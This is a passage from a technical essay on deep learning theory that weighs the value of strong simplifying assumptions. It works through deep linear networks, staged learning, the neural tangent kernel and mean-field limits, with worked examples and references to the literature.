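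Experiments could still fail to expose an error in two ways. First, a theory with several assumptions can be right by accident or wrong for an unclear reason, and if the theorists already knew the result, they could have chosen the assumptions to fit. Second, Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, which they accept in exchange for a simple theory of realistic systems. This expectation is reasonable, but it makes cheap experiments less decisive. If a prediction fails on a small network, a defender can say that the network was too small, and few people can afford to repeat the test on a large one.

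Theorists can answer this by stating in advance where a theory should work. A theory that is supposed to become more accurate with width predicts a trend across widths, which researchers can check on networks small enough to train. If the errors don't shrink as the networks get wider, small size alone can't explain the failure. Premise 3 is therefore true of theories that include such a statement and doubtful for those without one.

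### Premise 4: weaker assumptions give less

The main evidence for premise 4 is that the bounds from statistical learning theory, even when non-vacuous, explain little about how a network learns. But statistical learning theory is only one alternative.

Another approach is to study small real systems. *The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM* compares toy problems and small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to Mendel's peas, whose traits a biologist could isolate and count. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* makes a similar case for neuroscience models with just a few neurons. A small trained network is a real network, so studying it doesn't require the false assumption that networks are infinitely wide or lack nonlinearities. But a mechanism found in a small network may not persist in a large one. *The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM* acknowledges that many treatments that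 work in mice fail in people.

Exact results are also possible without most of the strong assumptions. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights constant throughout training. In the two-weight network, this difference is w₁² − w₂². If the weights start at 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.08, and since their product ends at 1, they must end at 1.02 and 0.98. This result holds for any width or data distribution, but it assumes gradient flow. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary training breaks it only weakly and in predictable ways.

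This is a counterexample to a strict reading of premise 4. Defenders of the premise can reply that a conserved quantity in a large network restricts what training can do without showing what the network learns, and that the most detailed calculations of learning still come from models with several strong assumptions. That seems right about the results so far. Showing that weaker assumptions can never do as well would take another argument, and Levins asserted his trade-off without proving it.

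### The case for a mechanics of learning

The fullest recent defense of strong assumptions comes from Simon and colleagues, who predict a theory that they call "learning mechanics". They offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Line of evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Deep linear networks | Hydrogen atom |
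| Simplifying limits | Infinite width or depth | A gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Power laws for the loss | Kepler's laws |
| Theories of hyperparameters | Rules for setting the learning rate | Reynolds number |
| Universal phenomena | Similar representations in different networks | Critical phenomena |

Simon and colleagues hope to understand hyperparameters without having to solve the whole of training. Hyperparameters are the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used in each step). Engineers already do something similar for fluid flowing through a pipe. Calculating turbulent flow is extremely difficult, but they can predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent from the Reynolds number, a single quantity that depends on the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and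 viscosity.

The five lines don't all support the same premise. The solvable settings and the limits are evidence for premise 1. Empirical laws and universal phenomena are observations that would stand even if every solvable model were useless. These observations show that large networks have regularities simple enough to be worth explaining. Some of the universal phenomena are less certain than the rest, because recent work found that whether different networks seem to learn similar representations depends heavily on the similarity measure.

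Hyperparameters provide the most direct evidence for persistence. For example, if an engineer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, plain stochastic gradient descent often follows nearly the same path. Theorists derive this rule by treating the separate, noisy steps of training as a continuous random process. That assumption is false, but the rule is still useful. Rules for carrying settings over from narrow networks to wide ones are another example.

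Simon and colleagues call such results "local theories" because they cover one small part of deep learning and are useful without explaining a whole model. Other examples are new optimizers and methods that trace a network's output back to particular training data. They offer local theories as an answer to sceptics who think language models are too complicated to understand from first principles. To those who say decades of work have produced no theory, they reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. To the objection that the secret is in the data, they reply that we need a theory of data as well as one of learning. If what matters is a model's high-level behavior, they say, learning mechanics can be like physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms like biology, and the study of its behavior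 like psychology.

They also consider the objection that AI systems will understand themselves before we understand them. They expect breakthroughs to come from scientists who use AI for some time, and argue that human oversight will need a theory people can follow.

*Quick Paper Review*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that the case for some theory is stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. According to the review, theorists have mostly used learning mechanics to explain phenomena that experimenters had already found. The main practical success, it says, is a set of rules for scaling hyperparameters, which engineers could have found by experiment or with simpler toy models. The reviewer also objects that the project offers no hope of identifying the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing that network.

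The lack of applications counts against the theory's usefulness, but not its truth. Simpler toy models also make strong assumptions, so their success is evidence for the general approach, though not for the more elaborate mathematics. The objection about scope is correct, and Simon and colleagues largely concede it by assigning questions of meaning to other fields. A theory of averages would give little help to an auditor who wants to know whether a particular model has learned to deceive.

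The complaint about explaining known facts is the most relevant to premise 3, but it applies only when the theorist could adjust the explanation. In 1915, Einstein used general relativity to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The explanation was strong evidence for general relativity because he could not adjust the theory to fit the anomaly.

In the comments, one reader argued instead that if a sophisticated theory of learning explains so little about the most advanced language models, most of the complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer answered that the random-label experiments had already shown much the same in 2016, and asked why a theory of data should be any more useful. The reviewer also questioned whether an adequate explanation has to exist. Simon and colleagues can point to regularities such as the power laws, which make an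 explanation likely for some quantities but don't show that one exists for everything a network does.

### What physicists knew about the sun

A related dispute, over how much a young theory should already be able to explain, took place in the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay about the random-label experiments. A commenter named Dmitry imagined people before the Second World War who feared that the sun would destroy the earth. Their physics included idealized heuristics, such as treating the sun as a perfect radiator, limiting cases, such as Newtonian mechanics, and one small system they understood well, the hydrogen atom. None of these explained the sun, but developing such tools eventually led physicists to the standard model of particle physics. Anyone who had judged the tools by how much of the sun they explained would have given up too early.

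The essay's author replied that physicists of that time knew a great deal about the sun. By 1925 Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin had worked out what its atmosphere was made of. Francis Aston, who had built an instrument for weighing atoms by 1920, found that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus. Arthur Eddington argued that this missing mass was the source of the sun's energy. Astronomers also knew how the brightness of stars depends on their mass, had observed white dwarfs, and had proposed neutron stars as another possible end state. The author compared scaling laws in deep learning theory to the relation between mass and brightness, and suggested that infinite limits might roughly correspond to the end states. In the author's view, the theory has almost nothing that corresponds to the sun's composition or its source of energy.

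A short calculation shows how much an estimate of the sun's lifetime depends on knowing its source of energy. The sun has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kg and radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second. If a tenth of that mass is hydrogen that turns into helium, and 0.7% of that hydrogen's mass becomes energy according to E = mc², the sun can shine for about 10 billion years. This calculation ignores almost everything about the sun except its fuel and brightness, but it gives the right order of magnitude. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used a physical theory that did not include nuclear energy and estimated the sun's age at about 20 million years.

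Kelvin's case, which the essay also mentions, supports premise 3 and weakens premise 2. Biologists already had evidence that the earth was hundreds of millions of years old, so scientists could tell that something was wrong long before anyone knew which assumption was wrong. But that assumption had left out the mechanism itself, and refining the calculation could not have restored it.

Dmitry conceded that his comment oversimplified the history. The author conceded that calculating how fast hydrogen fuses requires the theory of the weak nuclear force, so research that had seemed irrelevant to the sun turned out to matter. (The author later became slightly more positive about one line of work on wide networks.) They still disagreed about how much patience a theory deserves. The author wants any theory that claims to explain large parts of deep learning either to offer a new insight, as relativity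 and quantum mechanics did, or to produce experimental results interesting enough to justify trust in it. This seems a fair demand, because nobody knows in advance whether a young theory resembles Kelvin's or Eddington's.

### Tests for persistence

We can't tell from the analogy with physics whether a given mechanism persists, but theorists have several ways to test it. One is to drop one assumption at a time. The rule for the two-weight network assumed gradient flow and two equally small weights. With steps of size 0.1, starting both weights ten times smaller delays learning by about 24 steps, close to the 23 predicted under gradient flow, so the mechanism persists. If instead one weight starts at 1 and the other at 0.01, the output reaches half its target after 0.6 units of time, and making the smaller weight ten times smaller adds 0.01. The flat stretch therefore requires both weights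 to start small but depends very little on the steps being infinitely small.

Assumptions can also interact, so dropping two together can have an effect that dropping either alone does not. Saxe and colleagues made four assumptions in their analysis of deep linear networks. Each can be kept or dropped, which gives 16 combinations, and someone could try them all on small networks.

Theorists should also state their predictions before they measure. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish a prediction and an analysis plan before the experiment. A prediction is more informative if it covers a range of widths, learning rates or datasets, including some where the theory is expected to fail.

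Comparing models is most informative when they share as few assumptions as possible. Two infinite-width theories that agree may both be wrong because they assume infinite width. If a theory of finite linear networks gives the same answer, that assumption is unlikely to be the source of an error, though one that all three share, such as gradient flow, still could be. When models disagree, their differing predictions show which experiment to run.

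The most demanding test is to calculate the error that an assumption introduces. For infinite width, the ratio of depth to width determines the size of the correction. In the two-weight network, the first correction to gradient flow multiplies the delay by 1 + η/2, where η is the step size. At a step size of 0.1, this adds 5%, which matches the actual increase. At a step size of 1, it adds 50%, while the actual increase is 44%, so a theorist who knew only the correction could tell that gradient flow was not a safe assumption at that step size.

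## Removing the nonlinearity: deep linear networks

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear function between its layers. With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The product W₂W₁ is also a matrix, so a single layer could represent every function this network can.

Adding a second layer to a linear network changes how it trains. In the smallest case, each layer has one weight and the target is 1. A single layer then has the loss ½(1 − w)², a parabola with one minimum. Two layers have the loss ½(1 − w₂w₁)², which is flat at the origin and lowest along the curve w₂w₁ = 1. The gradient for each weight depends on the other weight, so the learning equations are nonlinear even though the network computes a linear function. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) therefore treats deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

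### The two-layer solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the two-layer case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which appeared at a conference in 2014. With squared error, the data affect training only through two matrices of averages. C = E[xxᵀ] describes how the inputs vary together, and M = E[yxᵀ] is the correlation between inputs and desired outputs. Under gradient flow, the weights obey

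τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁C)

τ dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ,

where τ is a time constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller.

These equations are hard to solve in general, but two more assumptions split them into small independent problems. The first is that the inputs are "whitened" (uncorrelated, with equal variance), so C is the identity matrix. The correlation matrix M can be written as a sum of modes, M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, called its singular value decomposition. Each mode pairs an input pattern v with an output pattern u, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. If a network receives the name of an animal or plant and outputs its properties, one mode might contrast animals with plants. That mode is stronger than one that contrasts canaries with salmon, because it accounts for more properties.

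The second assumption is an aligned start. Each direction in the hidden layer connects the input pattern of one mode to the output pattern of the same mode, with weight b on the way in and c on the way out. Patterns of different modes are perpendicular, so all terms that mix modes vanish. Each mode then has its own pair of equations:

τ db/dt = c(s − cb), τ dc/dt = b(s − cb).

The strength that the network gives to the mode is a = cb. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a). If b and c start equal they stay equal, so b² = c² = a and

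τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Dividing by a(s − a) and integrating gives ln(a/(s − a)) = 2st/τ + constant, and therefore

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

where a₀ is the starting value. The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). The two-weight network with a target of 1 is the case s = 1.

Suppose τ = 1, a₀ = 0.01, and the network has two modes with strengths 4 and 1. The strong mode reaches half strength at ln(399)/8 = 0.75, and the weak one at ln(99)/2 = 2.30. At time 1.02, the strong mode is at 90% of its final value and the weak one at 7%. The loss falls from about 8.5 to about 0.5, stays there for a while, and then falls to zero. The second layer causes this learning in stages, since a network with only one layer would obey τ da/dt = s − a, and both modes would reach half strength at about 0.69.

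If training stops at time 1.5, the network has learned almost all of the strong mode and 17% of the weak one. The number of modes in a matrix is its rank, so theorists call this a low-rank bias. According to Simon and colleagues, small starting weights, more layers, noisier training steps and a penalty on large weights all strengthen it. One hypothesis is that the bias helps networks generalize, because the strong modes are mostly signal and the weak ones mostly noise.

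### What nonlinear networks have in common with linear ones

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a network whose hidden units applied tanh, an S-shaped function. The network learned the modes in the order the formula predicted, but somewhat later. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), psychology researchers had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants acquire concepts, and in 2019 Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks reproduce much of this development qualitatively, including the progression from broad categories to finer ones.

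Networks trained on image classification and similar tasks also tend to learn simple functions first. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found in 2019 that a linear classifier can account for the predictions of a highly nonlinear network early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later. The linear theory predicts which linear components a network learns first, but it can't predict that linear functions come before nonlinear ones, because it contains no nonlinear functions.

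The order in which networks learn mappings also depends on the optimizer and the architecture. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) measured the correlation between a mapping's simplicity and the speed at which networks learned it. In most settings, networks learned simpler mappings faster, but the order reversed for a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on images with the optimizer Adam. The same kind of network learned simpler mappings faster when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

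The preference for simple features can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularization and ensembles did not help.

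A linear model suggests a reason. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and a network receives two copies of it, 2y and y. Each copy has its own pair of weights. All the weights start equal, and the product of each pair starts at 0.01. Under gradient flow, the product for the larger copy grows twice as fast in percentage terms. When the network fits the label exactly, the larger copy contributes 93% of the output and the smaller one 7%. Learning then stops because no error remains. The neglect of the photographs is not inevitable, however, because *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to find networks that do use them in the same task, by treating a network's top-ranked components as its most important features.

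Plateaus and sudden drops in the loss also occur outside linear networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) cites stepwise loss curves in ResNets, other convolutional networks and vision transformers. Researchers saw these steps when they varied the scale of the starting weights or the strength of feature learning, so the steps are not a universal feature of training. A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out stages, because many small drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. The staged picture is therefore hard to refute from the total loss alone, and tracking individual skills or modes is a better test.

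Conserved quantities are the most exact result that linear and nonlinear networks share. In the linear network, b² − c² stays constant for each mode, and the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant for whole layers. In a ReLU network, the difference in squared weights stays constant. Rawal and DeWeese recount that Du and colleagues proved this ReLU version in 2018, and that later work derived conservation laws from the symmetries of nonlinear architectures more generally.

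Smooth functions such as tanh lack the rescaling symmetry of ReLU, and Rawal and DeWeese calculate the resulting error in the law. The error depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), which is zero for ReLU, where σ is the activation function, z its input and σ′ its slope. For tanh it is −0.0007 at z = 0.1, where the output is 0.10, and −0.34 at z = 1, where the output is 0.76. The law is therefore accurate early in training, when the inputs to the hidden units are small, and can fail badly later.

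### What the linear model leaves out

A deep linear network can't learn any nonlinear function of its input. Suppose there are two inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the desired output is their product, x₁x₂. Each input has zero correlation with the output, so M is zero and a deep linear network that starts near zero never learns anything. A network with two ReLU units and a constant can compute the product exactly, as max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1.

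The model also leaves out most of the structure of the data. Its equations contain only C and M, which are averages of products of two quantities. Training therefore proceeds identically on any two datasets with the same C and M, even if one consists of photographs and the other of Gaussian noise. A nonlinear network can also use statistics that involve three or more quantities, such as the arrangement of pixels that forms an edge. As its title indicates, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) extends the idea of staged learning to these statistics, which a theory based only on C and M cannot describe.

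### The case for solving linear models first

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that theorists should nonetheless study the layered structure of networks first, and turn to nonlinear activations only after fully exploring the limits of that approach. Their reason is that, in any product of layers, the size of one layer's weights controls how fast the other layers change. They call this the dynamical feedback principle and use it to explain several phenomena in nonlinear networks, including the sudden appearance of new skills, grokking and neural collapse.

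Nam and colleagues' most detailed example is a task that combines many parity problems, whose frequencies follow a power law. In a parity problem, the network must determine whether the number of ones among certain bits is even or odd. The linear model has a separate pair of weights for each problem and predicts an S-shaped learning curve for each. Nam and colleagues calibrated the model on the first problem and compared its predictions for the others with the behavior of a two-layer ReLU network. The model closely predicted how the network learned these problems as training time, data or network size increased.

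This is a good test of the timing because the curves for the later skills had no free parameters. But the linear model is given the parity functions, while the ReLU network has to learn them, so the model explains when skills appear but not how the network finds the features they require. Nam and colleagues reply that the power-law frequencies separate the skills in time, so the network learns them almost independently. That would justify modeling the skills separately, but not supplying the parity functions in advance.

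In neural collapse, an image classifier's last hidden layer ends with only as many independent directions as there are classes. For example, a ResNet trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 ends with ten. Conservation can explain this in linear networks. If the weights start small, the conserved difference between the layers is close to zero, so both layers end with the same rank. The output layer needs only one direction per class, so the hidden layer ends with no more than that. Nam and colleagues expect this to hold approximately in nonlinear networks, but their derivation doesn't prove it.

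In the linear model, starting weights that are large relative to the target prevent the feedback between layers. Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that reducing the ratio of starting weights to target removed grokking, the delay before generalization, in an MLP on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. This supports the linear model better than a similar-looking curve would, because the model identifies a setting that experimenters can change.

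Nam and colleagues acknowledge that some phenomena may require nonlinear activations, which would make linear models too simple. They point out that grokking also seemed to depend on the complexities of algorithmic tasks until simpler models reproduced it. Linear models are useful as a control, because if one shows a phenomenon, nonlinearity isn't necessary for it. But the phenomenon could still have a different cause in a nonlinear network, so researchers also need to run an experiment on the real system.

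### Dropping the other assumptions

Theorists can keep the network linear and drop the remaining assumptions one at a time. If the inputs aren't whitened, each input's variance affects how soon the network learns it. Suppose the desired output is x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are independent, with variances 4 and 1. If each input has its own pair of equal weights with a starting product of 0.01, the network reaches half the correct coefficient for x₁ at time 0.57 and for x₂ at time 2.30, although both correct coefficients are 1. Measuring an input in centimeters instead of meters multiplies its variance by 10,000, so a change of units can alter the order in which the network learns the inputs.

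In that example, the main directions of variation in the inputs match the modes of the task. When they don't match, the modes no longer evolve separately. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, conjecture that a network with very small starting weights still learns one rank at a time, and that after k stages it computes the best rank-k linear prediction. The direction that grows first is the strongest one in M, which may differ from the best single direction for prediction, so the network has to adjust its directions as it learns. The conjecture is unproved, but it predicted the course of learning well when they trained linear networks on Gaussian inputs, both when the directions matched and when they didn't.

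Starting with aligned weights matters little if the weights are small enough. Suppose a hidden unit starts with tiny, equal components along modes of strength 4 and 1. While the network's output is near zero, these components grow like e^(4t) and e^t, so after one unit of time the first is about 20 times larger than the second. Small random weights thus become aligned with the strongest mode before the loss changes much.

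Equal starting weights in the two layers matter more, because the plateau disappears, as it did in the two-weight network, when one layer starts with much larger weights. If b stays much larger than c, b² is nearly constant and τ da/dt is approximately b²(s − a), the equation of a single layer. This is a simple case of lazy training, in which the internal representations barely change. According to Nam and colleagues, theorists have found exact solutions for linear networks with any uniform imbalance between the layers, provided the input and output have the same number of dimensions. In these solutions, learning changes gradually from staged to lazy as the imbalance grows.

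Finite steps delay learning slightly, as in the two-weight network. With τ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the mode of strength 4 reaches half strength at about time 0.85 instead of 0.75. Larger steps can prevent convergence. Near its target, a mode of strength s is stable only if the step size is below 1/s, or 0.25 for the strong mode. At a step size of 0.3, the strong mode jumps back and forth across its target, while the weak mode still converges. The strongest mode therefore limits the step size for the whole network, so weak modes need many steps.

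### Staged learning in nonlinear networks

Kunin and colleagues extend the staged picture to two-layer networks with nonlinear activations. Their method, Alternating Gradient Flows, approximates training from very small weights by dividing the hidden units into dormant and active ones:

1. Each dormant unit turns toward the direction in which its output correlates most with the network's remaining error. Its weights stay tiny, so the loss hardly changes.
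2. The first dormant unit to grow past a threshold becomes active.
3. The active units together reduce the loss as far as they can. This leaves a new error, and the process starts again.

They applied the method to modular addition with a network whose hidden units square their input. Each number from 0 to 19 is represented by a shifted copy of a template of 20 values. The network receives copies shifted by a and b and must output the template shifted by a + b. M is zero here, as it is for the product of two inputs, so a deep linear network would learn nothing if its weights started small.

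In their experiment the template was the sum of three waves with amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5, in the units of the Fourier transform. The theory predicts that the network learns the strongest wave first, and that the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The network's 18 hidden units split into groups, each specialized in one wave, and learned the waves in the predicted order. The initial correlation that drives this learning is proportional to the cube of the amplitude, so halving the amplitude reduces the correlation to an eighth.

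This result drops the assumption of linearity but relies on other strong assumptions. The network has two layers, very small starting weights and a quadratic activation function, and the derivation assumes that all units that learn the same wave become active together. Kunin and colleagues proved that their method matches gradient flow for linear networks in which each input has its own pair of weights, but for other networks the evidence comes from simulations.

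Rawal and DeWeese allow any number of layers and smooth activations such as tanh, but study only the first plateau. In their analysis, the first r layers start with small weights of size ε and the rest start at ordinary size. If r is 2, the plateau's length grows like ln(1/ε), as in the two-layer linear network. If r is 3 or more, it grows like 1/ε^(r−2), so making the small weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau tenfold for r = 3 and a hundredfold for r = 4. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor. Deep linear networks follow similar laws, and experiments with nonlinear networks agreed closely with the theory.

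They find that if the target combines several nonlinear features and the network has a single output, the network begins to learn all the features at once, in fixed proportions. This is consistent with the staged picture. A linear network with one output would do the same, because M would have only one row and therefore only one mode. Any separate stages must come after the first plateau. The theory also requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, which excludes the product of two inputs and modular addition.

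According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that staged learning occurs in linear networks and in two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data. They do not yet know whether it continues throughout the training of deeper nonlinear networks.

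## Letting the width go to infinity: one assumption, two opposite theories

A deep linear network is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. Infinite width can produce a model that is linear in its weights but not in its inputs. Whether it does depends on the factor that multiplies the network's output.

### Two ways to scale the output

Consider a network with N hidden units and a single training example, whose input and target are both 1. Without the nonlinearity, the calculation is exact. The output is

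f = s(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N),

where bᵢ is the weight into hidden unit i, aᵢ is the weight out of it, and s is the output scale. The weights start as random numbers of typical size 1, in pairs that cancel so that f starts at zero.

Without the pairing, the sum of N random products would have a typical size of √N. The conventional scale is therefore s = 1/√N, which keeps the typical size of the starting output near 1. The alternative is s = 1/N, which makes the output an average over the units.

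Suppose N is 10,000. With s = 1/√N = 0.01, the slope of the output with respect to each weight is about 0.01. If each of the 20,000 weights moves by about 0.005 in the helpful direction, it adds about 0.00005 to the output, and together they add the required 1. Training therefore ends when each weight has changed by about half a percent. With s = 1/N = 0.0001, the slopes are 100 times smaller, so each weight has to move about 100 times as far.

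Under gradient flow, the exact solution is that aᵢ becomes aᵢ cosh u + bᵢ sinh u, and likewise for bᵢ, where sinh 2u = 1/(sN) at the end of training. This gives:

| Output scale | Width | Typical change in each weight | Increase in the sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 100 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 1/√N | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005% |
| 1/N | 100 | 0.47 | 41% |
| 1/N | 10,000 | 0.47 | 41% |

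The second scale, s = 1/N, also needs a learning rate N times larger. Without this change, the output initially moves toward its target at a rate of only 2/N, compared with 2 when s = 1/√N.

How far the weights move depends only on the product sN. A network with two hidden units and s = 50 has the same product, 100, as one with 10,000 units and s = 0.01, so its weights also change by half a percent. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach proved a general version of this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes nearly any smooth model train lazily, provided the output starts at zero. For squared error, their test for laziness multiplies the initial error by the model's curvature with respect to its weights and divides by the square of the model's slope. A result much smaller than 1 guarantees lazy training. In the example the result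 is 1/(2sN), which is 0.005 for the wide network with the conventional scale and 0.5 with s = 1/N.

### The neural tangent kernel

If the weights barely move, the slopes barely change either. A theorist can then replace the network by a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This "linearized" network is linear in θ but can still be a complicated function of x, because the slopes depend on x.

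A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the similarity that matters for gradient descent. For each weight, multiply the slope of the output at x by the slope at x′, and add up the results over all the weights. Under gradient flow with squared error, the output at any input x then changes according to

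df(x)/dt = K(x, x₁)(y₁ − f(x₁)) + … + K(x, xₙ)(yₙ − f(xₙ)).

Each training example's error changes the output at x in proportion to the similarity between that example and x. The equation holds for a network of any width, but K generally changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with the conventional scaling, K approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and that in this limit it stays constant during training. The limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. Their proof assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed training time and a smooth nonlinearity, and takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time.

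In the example network, the kernel is s² times the sum of squared weights, so the last column of the table also shows how much the kernel grows. The two layers contribute equally to the kernel. Jacot and colleagues point out that the lower layers also learn in the infinite-width limit. The change in any single hidden unit shrinks with width, but the combined effect of all the changes does not. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* is therefore misleading when it describes the limit as one in which only the last layer's weights change noticeably.

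With a constant kernel, a theorist can solve the equation exactly. Suppose there are two training inputs, each with similarity 2 to itself and 1 to the other, and that their targets are 1 and 0. If both outputs start at zero, they follow

f₁ = 1 − ½e^(−3t) − ½e^(−t) and f₂ = ½e^(−t) − ½e^(−3t).

The first example's error initially raises both outputs, so the second rises to 0.19 before returning to its target of 0. The average of the two outputs approaches its final value three times as fast as their difference does.

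At the end of training, the prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y,

where K is the matrix of similarities between training inputs, k(x) lists their similarities to x, and y lists the targets. This method is kernel regression, and statisticians used it long before anyone connected it with the training of neural networks. In the example, K⁻¹y is (2/3, −1/3), so an input with similarities 1.5 and 1 to the two training inputs gets the prediction 0.67.

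### What the kernel theory gained

The loss of a neural network is a non-convex function of its weights, so gradient descent might get stuck. But squared error is a convex function of the network's outputs, with a single minimum. If the kernel is fixed and positive definite (all its eigenvalues are above zero), training reaches that minimum. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019), the smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence.

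The other eigenvalues determine which parts of a task the network learns first. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues estimated the two largest as 0.0457 and 0.00108. The error therefore halves in about 15 units of time along the first component and about 640 along the second. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the starting output only along the second component. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely.

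On a small task with four training points, the infinite-width formula also predicted the distribution of outputs after training reasonably well, even for networks of width 50. But such a simple task does not require a network to learn new features. On another task, the kernel grew noticeably during 200 steps of training at width 500 and much less at width 10,000.

The theory also gives bounds on generalization. Unlike the capacity bounds that the random-label experiments ruled out, these depend on the labels. One such bound grows with yᵀK⁻¹y. In the example with two training inputs, this quantity is 2/3 if both labels are 1, but 2 if one is 1 and the other is −1. The bound is therefore tighter when similar inputs have similar labels.

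Theorists then predicted the average test error of kernel regression for arbitrary targets, given the structure of the inputs. Simon and colleagues say that these predictions are accurate for linearized networks and that linearized models also reproduce double descent and scaling laws. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits the tangent kernel with reviving research on kernel regression in general.

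### What the kernel theory left out

These results apply to real networks only if real networks train lazily. Chizat and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the output of an image network called VGG-11 by factors from 1 to 10 million. As the factor grew, the network became more nearly linear in its weights. Its accuracy fell sharply and then leveled off. They also trained wider versions of VGG-11 and a ResNet, and compared them with simpler methods that use fixed features:

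| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Random features | not reported | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | not reported | 82.3% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gap of about 30 points overstates what feature learning contributes. The linearized networks had more than enough weights to fit their training data but failed to do so, because some of the kernel's eigenvalues were so small that training hardly progressed along the corresponding components. Chizat and colleagues cite another group's linearized network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4%. The best fixed-feature method in the table is about 7 points below the standard ResNet. These comparisons use different architectures and data preparation, but 7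 to 14 points is probably a fairer estimate than 30.

Chizat and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on artificial data. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a network with three hidden units, using 100-dimensional inputs. As the networks became wider, the test error increased with the scale 1/√N but stayed close to zero with 1/N. Since the task and architecture were the same, this is strong evidence that the choice of scale caused the difference.

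A counting argument shows why a fixed kernel has trouble with such tasks. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent numbers, all +1 or −1, and the target is the product of two of them. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and their products are all uncorrelated. A kernel regression on n examples predicts a weighted sum of the same n functions, whatever the labels are. Averaged over the possible pairs, such a sum can account for at most n/4,950 of the target's variance, or about 20% with 1,000 examples. A network that learns features is not bound by this limit because its kernel changes to suit the target.

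Simon and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) and Vyas and colleagues (2022) as evidence that linearized networks often need too many examples. They also cite recent evidence that language models are in a nearly linearized regime during fine-tuning, when an already trained model is trained a little further. This is plausible because the model already has useful features and its weights need to change only slightly. The kernel theory may therefore describe fine-tuning better than it describes initial training.

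### The mean-field limit

With the scale 1/N, the output is an average over the hidden units. In a network of 10,000 units, no single unit has much effect on this average, but the error in the output affects how every unit's weights change during training. A theorist can therefore track the distribution of the units instead of each unit. Physicists call this a mean-field theory, because an average "field" replaces the interactions among many objects. Four groups developed the version for two-layer networks around 2018.

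In the example network, each unit is a point (a, b), and the units start as a round cloud. Training turns the cloud into an ellipse by stretching it 55% along the line a = b and shrinking it 36% in the perpendicular direction. Once the network has enough units, adding more doesn't change the final ellipse. This is a very simple form of feature learning, since the weights into the hidden units change substantially and in a direction that the task determines.

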